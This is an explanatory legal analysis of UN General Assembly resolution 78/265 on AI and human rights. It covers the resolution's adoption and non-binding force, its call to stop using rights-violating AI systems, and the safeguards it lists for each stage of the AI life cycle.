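# Human rights and AI life-cycle provisions of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265

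## How the resolution was adopted and what legal force it has

The United Nations General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. It was the Assembly's first resolution on artificial intelligence (AI) in general. The United States led the work on the resolution, whose title refers to seizing the opportunities that "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems offer for sustainable development. Most of its 13 numbered paragraphs concern how AI could speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for 2030 that the Assembly set in 2015, and how poorer countries could share in the benefits. The Assembly also stated that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems and should stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution covers only AI "in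 the non-military domain".

These provisions are all recommendations, so a state that ignores them breaks no law unless another rule already obliges that state to do what they recommend.

### From draft to adoption

The United States tabled the draft, A/78/L.49, on 11 March 2024, which many accounts wrongly give as the date of adoption. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March, at its 63rd plenary meeting, according to the library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The UN issued the final text on 1 April.

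The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024), lists 123 states that put their names to the draft as sponsors, a little under two thirds of the membership. This is consistent with Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), which says "more than 120 other Member States" backed the American draft. The sponsors included China, India, Brazil, South Africa and all 27 members of the European Union, but not Russia, Iran, Cuba or Mexico. Argentina, Israel and Paraguay were also sponsors, which is relevant to how they voted later.

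The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, records that the American representative introduced the text by telling the Assembly that her country had engaged with over 120 countries to reach a global consensus. The Assembly then adopted it without a vote. No state had asked for one, but this does not mean that all 193 member states agree with every sentence, and 70 of them had not sponsored the draft.

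Many drafts first pass through one of the Assembly's six Main Committees, where delegates negotiate, propose amendments and explain their positions. The Third Committee handles human rights and the Second Committee economic questions. This draft went straight to the plenary, the meeting of the full Assembly, without passing through either. This route is not a mark of special importance, since resolutions on World Football Day and the International Day of the Markhor also took it. The human rights provisions therefore never went through the committee where governments usually debate such language and record how they interpret it.

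### What the verbs ask for

A General Assembly resolution opens with a preamble, whose unnumbered paragraphs begin with words like "recalling" or "recognizing". The preamble gives reasons and, in this case, defines the systems covered. In the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, the Assembly declares or requests things. Each operative paragraph begins with a verb, and diplomats negotiate over these verbs because they signal how much pressure the Assembly is applying. The ranking of verbs below follows diplomatic habit and has no legal consequence.

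| Verb | What the Assembly does with it | Main uses in resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|
| "urges" | presses for action | sharing good practice on data governance (paragraph 7) |
| "calls upon" | asks directly for action | help for developing countries (4), ceasing to use certain systems (5), the work of UN agencies (10) |
| "encourages" | favours a course and leaves the choice open | regulation (3), risk management and safeguards (6), conduct of companies (9) |
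| "invites" | makes a courteous offer, often to bodies the Assembly does not direct | companies, civil society and others who are not states (3, 4) |
| "emphasizes" | states a view and requests nothing | human rights throughout the life cycle (5), data governance (7) |

The resolution therefore uses its strongest verb for data governance and its next strongest for the call to stop using some systems. The verb introducing the long list of safeguards is mild, and the text softens it further with "where appropriate" and a reference to national priorities. The wording for companies is the weakest. The Assembly only "encourages" them to follow laws that already apply to them and to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011.

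Paragraph 5 is the only place in the resolution where the word "must" appears, but the verb "emphasizes" introduces its life-cycle sentence. The Assembly states an obligation there without creating one, which makes sense only if the obligation comes from another source.

### Why it does not bind

Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter set out the General Assembly's general powers. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it. Article 11 applies this to peace and security, and Article 12 restrains the Assembly while the Security Council is dealing with a dispute. Article 13, the closest fit for a text like 78/265, lets the Assembly start studies and make recommendations to develop international law and help realise human rights. Article 14 covers the peaceful settlement of difficult situations. The Assembly's resolutions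 under these articles are recommendations, whereas member states agree under Article 25 to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Assembly can bind its members on some internal matters, above all the UN budget, but not on AI policy.

The Assembly also did not create a monitoring body, require states to report or attach sanctions. A non-binding resolution can still provide for follow-up. Six days earlier, in resolution 78/264 on Islamophobia, the Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special envoy and to report within a year on the measures states had taken. Resolution 78/265 contains no such request. Its closest equivalent is a call for UN agencies to keep assessing their own response to AI and to report on progress, within their existing mandates and resources.

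Human rights treaties, unlike the resolution, bind the states that ratify them. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties to respect and ensure rights such as privacy and equal protection of the law, and to report periodically to a committee of independent experts. If police in one of these states use a face recognition system that violates the right to privacy, the state must end the violation, with or without the resolution. The United States is a party to the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and sponsoring resolution 78/265 did not change that.

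### Could it count as evidence of customary law?

A recommendation can also matter legally through customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Resolutions can provide evidence that states believe a practice is legally required, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Assembly recalls in the first lines of 78/265. Like 78/265, the Declaration was adopted as a non-binding Assembly resolution, in 1948, but lawyers now widely regard parts of it, including the prohibition of torture, as customary law.

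The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out the usual test in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some states had argued that decades of Assembly resolutions condemning these weapons proved that using them was illegal. The Court accepted that resolutions can sometimes provide evidence of a rule or of an emerging *opinio juris*, the belief among states that they are legally bound. It said that whether a particular resolution does so depends on its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states regard it as expressing law. A series of resolutions may also show *opinio juris* developing over time. The argument failed because many states had voted against the nuclear resolutions or abstained, and several nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence.

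In 2018 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the Assembly elects, restated in conclusion 12 of its work on identifying customary law that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself. A resolution may be evidence of a rule or contribute to its development, and a provision in it may reflect a rule if it corresponds to a general practice that states accept as law.

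Applying this to 78/265 requires specifying which rule is supposed to be customary. One candidate is that existing human rights law applies to AI at every stage of the life cycle. The other is that states must give up AI systems that cannot comply with that law or that pose "undue risks" to the enjoyment of rights.

The content of the life-cycle sentence is suited to a legal rule, because it is short and general and uses "must", the language of obligation. A sceptic would object that it adds little, since human rights law already governs what states do with any tool, and that repeating an existing duty is poor evidence of a new one. The call to stop using certain systems would add something, at least where it goes beyond violations to undue risks, but the Assembly worded it as a request. "Calls upon" suggests that states wanted something done, but not that they thought the law already required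 it. The Assembly also left "undue" undefined, so a court would struggle to apply it as a threshold.

The resolution had 123 sponsors and no state opposed it, so the conditions of its adoption look excellent compared with those of the nuclear resolutions. But silence is hard to interpret. A government might let a text pass because it believes the human rights sentences state the law, because it wants the paragraphs on technology transfer, or because the text is non-binding and not worth opposing. In the UN's summary of the meeting, the American introduction is about consensus, development and the need to stop anyone using AI to undermine peace and human rights. These political aims are compatible with a belief in a legal duty but do little to prove one.

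### The later votes

The last part of the Court's test is the series of resolutions, where the record is more mixed. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/215, on human rights in the context of digital technologies, by 174 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions. It is related to the AI resolution, whose preamble cites an earlier Assembly text with the same title as 80/215. ISHR, a human rights organisation that follows UN negotiations, noted that states had previously adopted the digital text by consensus and that this version needed a vote in committee, where it got 169 votes in favour.

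The three opponents were probably Argentina, Israel and the United States. *General Assembly Adopts 35 Texts of Its Third Committee*, the UN's summary of the plenary meeting on the committee's last batch of texts, does not break down the vote on this resolution by country. But those three were the only states to vote against two other texts from the same committee a few days earlier, on social development and on women's rights, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The inference is uncertain because the three votes against a consumer safety text that day came from Israel, Paraguay and the United States.

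A vote against a text is evidence about the law only if the voter objects to the law in it, so the reasons for these votes matter more than their number. The United States explained its position on the committee's output as a whole. At the plenary, the United Nations reported, the American delegate said that Washington had engaged "selectively" and dismissed many of the drafts as "a globalist wish list". In its *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025), the US Mission to the UN wrote that its votes against such texts "did not signal an argument over the merits" of the causes concerned, and that it was rejecting what it called a performative exercise. Taken at its word, the mission neither denied nor endorsed the view that human rights law applies to digital technology. Consensus also broke down more widely that year, when 41 of the committee's 56 proposals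 went to a vote. The European Union complained that these included almost all the texts that states used to adopt by consensus.

A state can also support a resolution while disagreeing with part of it. Speaking for India in November 2025, Mangalanandan praised the negotiators of the digital text but entered a reservation about its unequivocal condemnation of internet shutdowns (*Explanation of Position on the resolution "Promotion and protection of human rights"*, 2025). Vote tallies do not record such reservations, which is one reason lawyers also read explanations of position.

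The sharpest split came in late November 2026, when the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft supports two new UN bodies, an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Neither Russia nor any of these four countries had sponsored resolution 78/265.

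Reports differ on the number of abstentions, but the difference doesn't affect the outcome. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47, and Kommersant gives 42. The higher figure fits the attendance better because it brings the total to 183 states, the same as in the committee's vote on a text about sand and dust storms. But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions on a trade text, so the figure may be a copying error.

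At first sight, 57 votes against looks like the nuclear weapons problem all over again. The objections reported by EconoTimes point elsewhere:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive talks there had begun.
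- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom took the vote itself as showing that the text lacked consensus.

Russia denied that its draft duplicated existing processes. Its deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of trying to delay important decisions under various pretexts, Kommersant reported. None of these complaints concerns human rights, and the draft contains a sentence very close to the one from 2024, that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Russia, which did not sponsor the 2024 resolution, has now proposed the sentence itself, and many states that did sponsor it have voted against a text containing it. This is mildly good news for the life-cycle rule, because support for the wording now extends beyond the original sponsors. The press accounts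 don't mention an equivalent of the 2024 call to stop using certain systems, so it is unclear whether the draft includes one. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December 2026. Unless the plenary adopts it, the draft remains only a committee recommendation.

### The American turn

The United States has changed its position more than any other state. In 2024 it led resolution 78/265 and also voted for a resolution on the military use of AI. By late 2025, under President Trump, it had voted against a similar military text, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI,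 with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

The European states had not opposed the panel in the February vote, so their objection to the Russian draft in November can hardly have been to the panel itself. The United States objects more broadly to the UN steering AI governance at all.

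A state that sponsors a recommendation makes no formal commitment and may vote the other way the following year, but its change of mind may still matter for custom. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court said that the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects deserves attention. Few states are more affected by rules on AI than the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. A customary duty to withdraw AI systems would be hard to establish over American resistance, and hard even without it, because conclusion 12 requires practice as well as words. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, since February 2025. That is practice of a sort, but by 27 states applying their own legislation. A rule of general custom would need many more states to stop using such systems because they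 believe international law requires it.

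## Human rights throughout the life cycle and the call to stop using some systems

Paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265 contains the life-cycle rule and the call to stop using certain systems. A definition in the preamble lists the stages of the life cycle.

### The eleven stages

The UN General Assembly wrote that the life cycle of AI systems "includes" pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning, so there may be other stages. The list is not chronological, since sale and procurement are listed after use, and the Assembly did not explain how "use" differs from "operation".

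Covering sale as well as use extends the rule beyond whoever runs a system to its vendor and the state that allows its export. Suppose a company sells facial recognition software to a foreign police force, which uses it to identify protesters. Neither the company nor its home government has used the software, but either could have asked what the buyer wanted it for. In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had already urged states to control exports of surveillance technology that buyers might use against journalists or human rights defenders.

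A ministry buying an AI system has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can still demand accuracy figures and access for auditors. The High Commissioner advised states to avoid systems that could seriously harm rights and that nobody can meaningfully audit.

Decommissioning matters because switching a system off does not delete the data it collected, which someone may later use in ways nobody foresaw. A person denied a benefit through the system may also need its records to appeal. A state that stops using a system can therefore still have duties connected with it.

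The definition formally describes only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which by the same definition fully respect human rights. In paragraph 5 the Assembly dropped these adjectives and wrote of "artificial intelligence systems". The paragraph must cover untrustworthy systems too, since it would make no sense to ask states to stop violating rights with systems that respect them. It is less clear whether the definition's limit to non-military systems also applies to paragraph 5.

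### Paragraph 5, clause by clause

Paragraph 5 has three parts. In the first, the Assembly emphasizes that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the AI life cycle. Respecting a right means not violating it, and protecting it means stopping others, including companies, from violating it. "Promoted" is vaguer. Human rights lawyers usually use "fulfil" as the third verb, meaning that the state takes active steps to make the right a reality. Paragraph 5 omits "fulfilled", although the Assembly had used all four verbs three months earlier in the preamble of resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023).

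The Assembly did not specify who must respect and protect human rights. Under the human rights treaties, states have that duty. As the High Commissioner pointed out, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires states to protect people against interference by private parties. The duty therefore applies to developers indirectly, through the laws of their own governments.

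The second part is the stop-use clause. The Assembly "calls upon" states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to refrain from or cease using two kinds of AI system:

- systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" (the impossibility test);
- systems that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", especially for people in vulnerable situations (the undue-risk test).

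A system needs to meet only one of these tests for the call to apply. "Refrain from" applies to systems not yet in use and "cease" to those already in use. Because the clause covers only use, a government could follow it at home while letting a company develop the same system and sell it abroad, although the life-cycle sentence still applies to the sale.

The Assembly did not explain when the clause is "applicable" to companies and other stakeholders. The clause may apply whenever they use AI themselves, or only where national law gives them human rights duties. A private employer's hiring software is covered under the first reading but might not be under the second.

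The phrase about vulnerable situations affects how to measure risk. A facial recognition system may make few mistakes on average but many on members of one minority, so an assessor who follows the clause should check that minority's error rate as well as the average.

The Assembly did not name any technologies or give anyone the power to decide which systems meet the tests, so each government judges its own systems, including those its police and intelligence services want to keep.

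In the third part, the Assembly reaffirms that people's offline rights "must also be protected online", including throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted this established wording for the internet in 2012. It fits AI awkwardly, because some AI systems, such as a camera in a railway station, are not online in any ordinary sense, and the life-cycle sentence already covers them. The wording mainly rules out the argument that existing rights do not apply to new technology.

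### Where the wording came from

The stop-use clause began as a recommendation in the High Commissioner's 2021 report that states "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. She also recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems "unless and until" adequate safeguards were in place.

States took more than two years to adopt a version of the call to stop using some systems. The UN Human Rights Council responded within weeks with resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), in which it encouraged states and companies to check for human rights harm throughout the life cycle but proposed no ban or moratorium. The UN General Assembly took the same position in resolution 77/211 in December 2022. The Council went further in July 2023 with resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, in which it highlighted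 the need to "respect, protect and promote" rights throughout the life cycle and stressed that certain AI applications present an "unacceptable risk" to human rights.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, in October 2023. The Council acknowledged that some applications "may not be compatible" with human rights law, but did not ask anyone to stop using them. In 2021 it had listed "facial and emotional recognition" among the technologies affecting privacy, but it kept only facial recognition in the matching paragraph of the 2023 resolution. It added, however, that remote biometric surveillance, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, raises serious concerns about proportionality.

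The UN General Assembly adopted the clause in December 2023, in resolution 78/213. In the preamble, it strengthened the Council's "may not be compatible" to "are not compatible". In paragraph 19, it affirmed that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the AI life cycle, and that new technologies should provide new means of exercising rights and not infringe them. The request to stop using some systems is separate, in paragraph 20(b), where the Assembly also called on states to prevent harm to individuals from AI systems.

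| Text | Request | Systems covered | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Commissioner's report, September 2021 | ban, or moratorium on sale and use | those that cannot comply; those with high risk | adequate safeguards |
| Council resolution 54/21, October 2023 | none | some that "may not be compatible" with the law | none |
| Assembly resolution 78/213, December 2023 | "calls upon" states to refrain from or cease use | impossible to operate in compliance, or undue risks | adequate safeguards |
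| Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | the same | the same, with attention to people in vulnerable situations | none |
| Assembly resolution 79/175, December 2024 | "encourages" states to refrain from or cease use | the same two tests, with attention to privacy | adequate safeguards |

The Assembly merged the two paragraphs for resolution 78/265 and kept the life-cycle wording, both tests and the verb "calls upon". It left out the request to prevent harm, the sentence about new means of exercising rights, and the condition that use should stop "unless and until" safeguards exist.

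Removing the safeguards condition makes the impossibility test clearer. The High Commissioner's version most naturally applied only to moratoriums, but in 78/213 the condition follows both tests. Waiting for safeguards makes little sense if none could make a system lawful, and a government could have exploited the condition by announcing some safeguards and continuing to use the system. For systems that pose undue risks, however, the deletion means the Assembly no longer describes what would allow a state to resume use. The sensible reading is that the clause stops applying to a system once its risks are no longer undue.

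Nine months later, the UN General Assembly restored the condition but used a weaker verb. Paragraph 12 of its resolution 79/175, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, only "encourages" states and all relevant stakeholders to stop using such systems. It omits "where applicable", so it covers companies more clearly.

### Do the two tests add anything to existing law?

There is a simple argument that the impossibility test merely repeats the law:

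1. A state must not violate the human rights rules that bind it.
2. This is true whatever tool the state uses.
3. If a system is impossible to operate in compliance with those rules, every use of it violates them.
4. So the state must already stop using it, whether or not the Assembly asks.

The first two steps are well supported, though which rules bind a state depends on the treaties it has ratified. Courts apply these rules to software without a special rule on AI. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a welfare fraud detection system because it infringed the right to privacy. The High Commissioner reported that the system let authorities combine data on housing, benefits, education and health insurance, and that they aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods.

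Step 3 depends on what "impossible" means. If it means that no conceivable use of a system is lawful, the test covers almost nothing, because someone can usually find a harmless use, such as unlocking a phone with facial recognition. If it means that a state's actual use of the system is unlawful, the test covers much more, but existing law also covers those uses. The argument works for states on either reading.

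Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding. When the Assembly asks a company to stop using an AI system that cannot comply with human rights law, international law does not directly require the company to do so.

The undue-risk test could go further for states too, because a system can pose a risk before it violates anyone's rights. Suppose a city's camera network operates lawfully today, but the law lets any future mayor search it for political opponents. A court might find no violation so far, but an assessor could reasonably call the risk undue.

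Existing law partly addresses such risks. Any interference with privacy must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary and proportionate, and be the least intrusive option. States must also take positive steps to protect people. The Assembly listed undue risks separately from non-compliance, which suggests that it wanted states to act before a violation is certain. On that reading, the test is a precaution that goes beyond settled law. If "undue" is instead read as "disproportionate", the test adds little.

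The change from the High Commissioner's "high risk" to "undue risks" does more than soften the wording, because "high" describes the size of a risk, whereas "undue" requires someone to weigh it against a benefit. A hospital might justify a fairly high risk if a system saves lives, while a small risk to privacy could be undue if the only benefit is better-targeted advertising. Since nobody in particular has to do the weighing, the new word gives governments more room to excuse themselves.

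### Three test cases

Emotion recognition systems are meant to infer what people feel, often from their faces. The High Commissioner reported that this lacks a solid scientific basis, because researchers have found only a weak association between emotions and facial expressions, and expressions vary between cultures. She was particularly worried that police might use the results to decide whom to stop or whether a suspect is lying. A measure that cannot achieve its aim cannot be necessary for it, so these uses fail the ordinary legal test at an early step and are the best candidates for what the resolution calls systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law".

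Better AI models alone do not remove the objection, because the link between faces and feelings is weak. A system that combined faces with voice and other signals might be more accurate, but it would also intrude further into a suspect's mental life. The case against all emotion recognition is weaker, because a volunteer in a psychology experiment who agrees to the analysis and can leave at any time suffers no obvious violation of their rights.

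When police use live facial recognition in public places, they compare the face of everyone in view with a watchlist, which may deter people from joining a protest or visiting a place of worship. The High Commissioner nevertheless recommended a moratorium, not a permanent ban, until authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. This implies that some uses could conceivably be lawful, such as a short, judge-approved search for a kidnapped child.

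In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition after a peaceful one-man protest on the metro. The judges condemned that use but did not hold that police can never use the technology lawfully. Live facial recognition can therefore probably be used in compliance with human rights law, and the argument is about whether it poses undue risk. A permanent citywide network with a large watchlist would be very hard to defend. States have become more cautious about criticising such surveillance. In 2023 the Council stated without qualification that remote biometric surveillance raises serious concerns, but in resolution 79/175 the UN General Assembly limited the concern to use "without proper and specific safeguards".

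An employer trains hiring software on past decisions that favoured white, middle-aged men, and it marks down equally qualified women. The employer can retrain and retest the software, so it is not impossible to operate lawfully. But it discriminates in its present state, and the employer should stop using it until the repair works. The phrase "unless and until" described this case well. Resolution 78/265 leads to the same result if one treats the faulty version as the system that poses undue risks.

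It can be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers had corrected that fault but could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways. The stop-use clause applies to private employers only "where applicable", and national discrimination law matters much more in their case.

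### What nine civil society groups wanted

Nine organisations, including Access Now and Privacy International, issued a joint statement soon after the adoption, ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. They "strongly commend" the stop-use clause, describe getting such language into UN texts as difficult, and welcome the clause's extension beyond states to other stakeholders.

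They mainly asked states to name specific technologies, and wanted bans on emotion recognition and on software that claims to detect a person's gender, arguing that both infringe human rights "by design". This in effect applies the impossibility test to each technology as a whole, without examining each use. The argument is strong for gender detection wherever the software labels people without asking them, because it can misclassify transgender and non-binary people. It is also convincing for emotion recognition by police, employers and schools, but less so for research in which participants consent.

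The groups also called for standards to stop technology that does not comply with human rights from circulating. Such standards would address sale, which the stop-use clause does not mention. They asked states to negotiate a further AI resolution within the UN's human rights system, and criticised the American-led text for bypassing the Assembly's committees.

### Giving such a call legal effect

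The European Union and the United States have both adopted rules that require an end to certain uses of AI. The EU banned a list of practices, while the US government allowed continued use only with safeguards.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans practices that the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes in its guide *Prohibited practices* as ones that "inherently violate fundamental rights". This is close to the idea behind the impossibility test. Most of the bans cover placing a system on the market and putting it into service as well as using it, so a vendor can break the law before any customer uses the product.

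The Act treats the three test cases differently. The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban emotion recognition in police interrogations, which were among the High Commissioner's main concerns. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as finding a victim of abduction. This ban covers only the technology's use. The Act does not ban hiring software but treats it as high-risk and sets requirements for it, which suits a tool that the employer can repair.

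A list of banned AI practices also needs updating. On 2 December 2026, a new EU ban took effect on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The UN clause needed no amendment to cover these apps, since they plainly pose undue risks to privacy, but unlike the EU ban, it gave no regulator the power to fine anyone.

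On 28 March 2024, one week after the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies work, issued memorandum M-24-10. It required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety by 1 December 2024, or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The memorandum listed emotion detection, biometric identification by law enforcement and the screening of job applicants as uses presumed to affect rights. It banned none of them outright, so it was closer to the "unless and until" version of the UN clause than to the version the Assembly adopted.

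The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the basic mechanism. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI and must stop using systems that do not comply, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The new memorandum dropped separate requirements to look for algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable. An agency with a biased hiring tool must still assess its effects on civil rights, but has fewer specific instructions for finding the bias. Both memoranda apply only to the federal government's own use of AI, so a private employer could keep using the same tool.

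## Risk management and safeguards at each stage

Paragraph 5 is partly about AI systems that states should stop using, while paragraph 6 covers the systems they keep. Paragraph 6 lists 17 ways to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, lettered (a) to (q). Nine concern risks and safeguards, and the others deal with matters such as copyright, jobs and linguistic diversity.

The Assembly only "encourages" states to do these things. Six items begin with "Encouraging", so in those the Assembly encourages states to encourage others, usually without naming them. In the items on security (6f) and human rights safeguards (6l), it encourages states to strengthen investment in safeguards, which is weaker than asking for the safeguards themselves.

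The list does not follow the order of the life cycle, so an example helps to sort it by stage. Suppose a welfare ministry buys software that scores every benefit claim for the likelihood of fraud. Caseworkers investigate the highest-scoring claims and can suspend payments during the investigation.

### Before deployment

Under paragraph 6(b), states would encourage measures to identify, classify, evaluate, test, prevent and mitigate risks before anyone uses an AI system. For a ministry that uses software to detect fraudulent claims, the main risk is accusing honest people, and a high accuracy figure can hide it. Suppose 1% of a million claimants are committing fraud, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest claimants. It will flag 8,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest people, so about six in seven of those flagged will have done nothing wrong.

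The resolution sets no error rate at which a ministry should abandon the purchase of an AI system. A single number would not have worked, because wrongly flagging someone does far less harm if it leads to a phone call than if it stops their rent money. The Assembly could instead have asked states to set and justify a limit for each use.

The resolution also left open who does the testing. The vendor knows the software best but wants to sell it, and the ministry buying it may lack the skills to check it. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, found that public buyers have little time or space to question vendors' claims. Chile's standard tender language addresses this by asking suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, an analysis of bias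 and proposals for extra data protection.

Item 6(h) concerns bias, including "bias encoded in datasets". If investigators used to look hardest at immigrants, they will have found more fraud among immigrants, and software trained on their files will learn to focus on immigrants too. The Assembly encouraged states to facilitate common frameworks for finding and reducing such bias but did not define fairness. The ministry could aim to wrongly flag the same share of honest people in every group, or to make flags equally likely to be correct in every group. If fraud rates differ between groups, imperfect software generally cannot achieve both. The item also includes a warning against disproportionate effects on other people's beneficial uses of AI, which a vendor could cite to argue that a correction is too burdensome.

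### In operation

Software that passed its tests can get worse as fraudsters change their methods or the ministry changes its rules. Item 6(e) covers risk monitoring across the life cycle, with impact assessments "as appropriate". The ministry would track how many investigations find nothing, and for which groups. States would also foster "disclosure" of monitoring mechanisms and, on a broader reading, of the assessments. Under the narrower reading, a ministry could comply by announcing that it has a monitoring system, without publishing the results.

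Paragraph 6(f) covers security. The ministry holds files on a million people's incomes and households, so it needs to protect those files from theft and stop outsiders from tampering with the scores. The Assembly mentioned both physical security and the security of AI systems but set no standard for either.

Item 6(k), on notice, explanation and human oversight, matters most to claimants. The ministry would tell a claimant that software had flagged her claim and why. "Our records show a second adult at your address" would be a better explanation than "Your score was 92" because she can disprove it.

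The wording has two gaps here. First, the resolution refers to systems that "make or support decisions impacting end-users", but in the usual technical sense the end-user of the fraud software is the caseworker, not the claimant. The sensible reading includes the claimant, because the same item later mentions people "adversely impacted" by decisions. The second gap is harder to resolve through interpretation. Transparency extends to systems that only support decisions, but review and redress concern "automated decisions". If a caseworker approves every suspension, the ministry can say that a human decided, even if the caseworker had two minutes per file and never overruled the software.

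The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote that some automated decision-making is undesirable even with human oversight. It cited a bill in the Philippines that would let people choose a human alternative where suitable. The Assembly also mentioned such alternatives, but only "where appropriate and relevant".

### After harm

Item 6(c) covers feedback mechanisms through which end-users and third parties can report technical vulnerabilities and, "as appropriate", misuse and incidents. A caseworker or outside researcher who notices that the software keeps flagging people with foreign surnames should have somewhere to report it. The Assembly did not define an incident or say who receives the reports, how quickly they must act, or whether the caseworker is protected from retaliation by her employer.

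Paragraph 6(k) gives "effective redress and accountability" as an example of how to promote oversight, joined by "or" to the review of decisions and the human alternative. A state could therefore provide a review that corrects the claimant's future payments without returning the money she has already lost or compensating her for an eviction in the meantime.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is binding law and requires its parties to provide an effective remedy for violations of the rights in it. In 1987, in a case that F. H. Zwaan-de Vries brought against the Netherlands, the committee that monitors the Covenant found that the Covenant's equality clause covers unemployment benefits. So if the software discriminates against the claimant, she has a much stronger argument under the Covenant than under paragraph 6.

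The resolution also does not define AI, though it describes what makes AI systems trustworthy. A government could therefore argue that it does not cover a scheme like Australia's Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic. Robodebt wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023.

### Privacy and human rights throughout

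Item 6(j) calls for safeguarding privacy during testing and reporting, and in the use of personal data throughout the life cycle. This can conflict with testing for bias. To check whether the software treats disabled people or ethnic minorities worse, the ministry needs to know who they are, and it may have no lawful basis for collecting that information. The Assembly left each state to resolve this under its own law. One solution is for an independent statistics office to do the matching and give the ministry only the totals.

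Item 6(l) covers risk and impact assessments to protect human rights at all stages. Unlike 6(e), it does not qualify the assessments with "as appropriate", but it is one of the items about investment. Item 6(g) covers content labelling, which means tools such as watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated material. Labelling has little to do with scoring claims, though it might help caseworkers spot a fake payslip.

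### Qualifiers and missing elements

The opening words of paragraph 6 qualify every item. States should act "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities and circumstances", while implementing their own regulatory approaches. Some items add further qualifiers. A ministry that skips an impact assessment under 6(e) can therefore cite both the opening words and the item's own qualifier, and only the state itself judges whether either justifies the omission.

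The qualifiers cannot relax states' treaty obligations, because the resolution is a recommendation. Paragraph 6(a) itself refers to states' "obligations under international law" alongside their national priorities. A government that wants to cut welfare spending can choose a cheaper testing method, but it cannot use saving money to justify discrimination.

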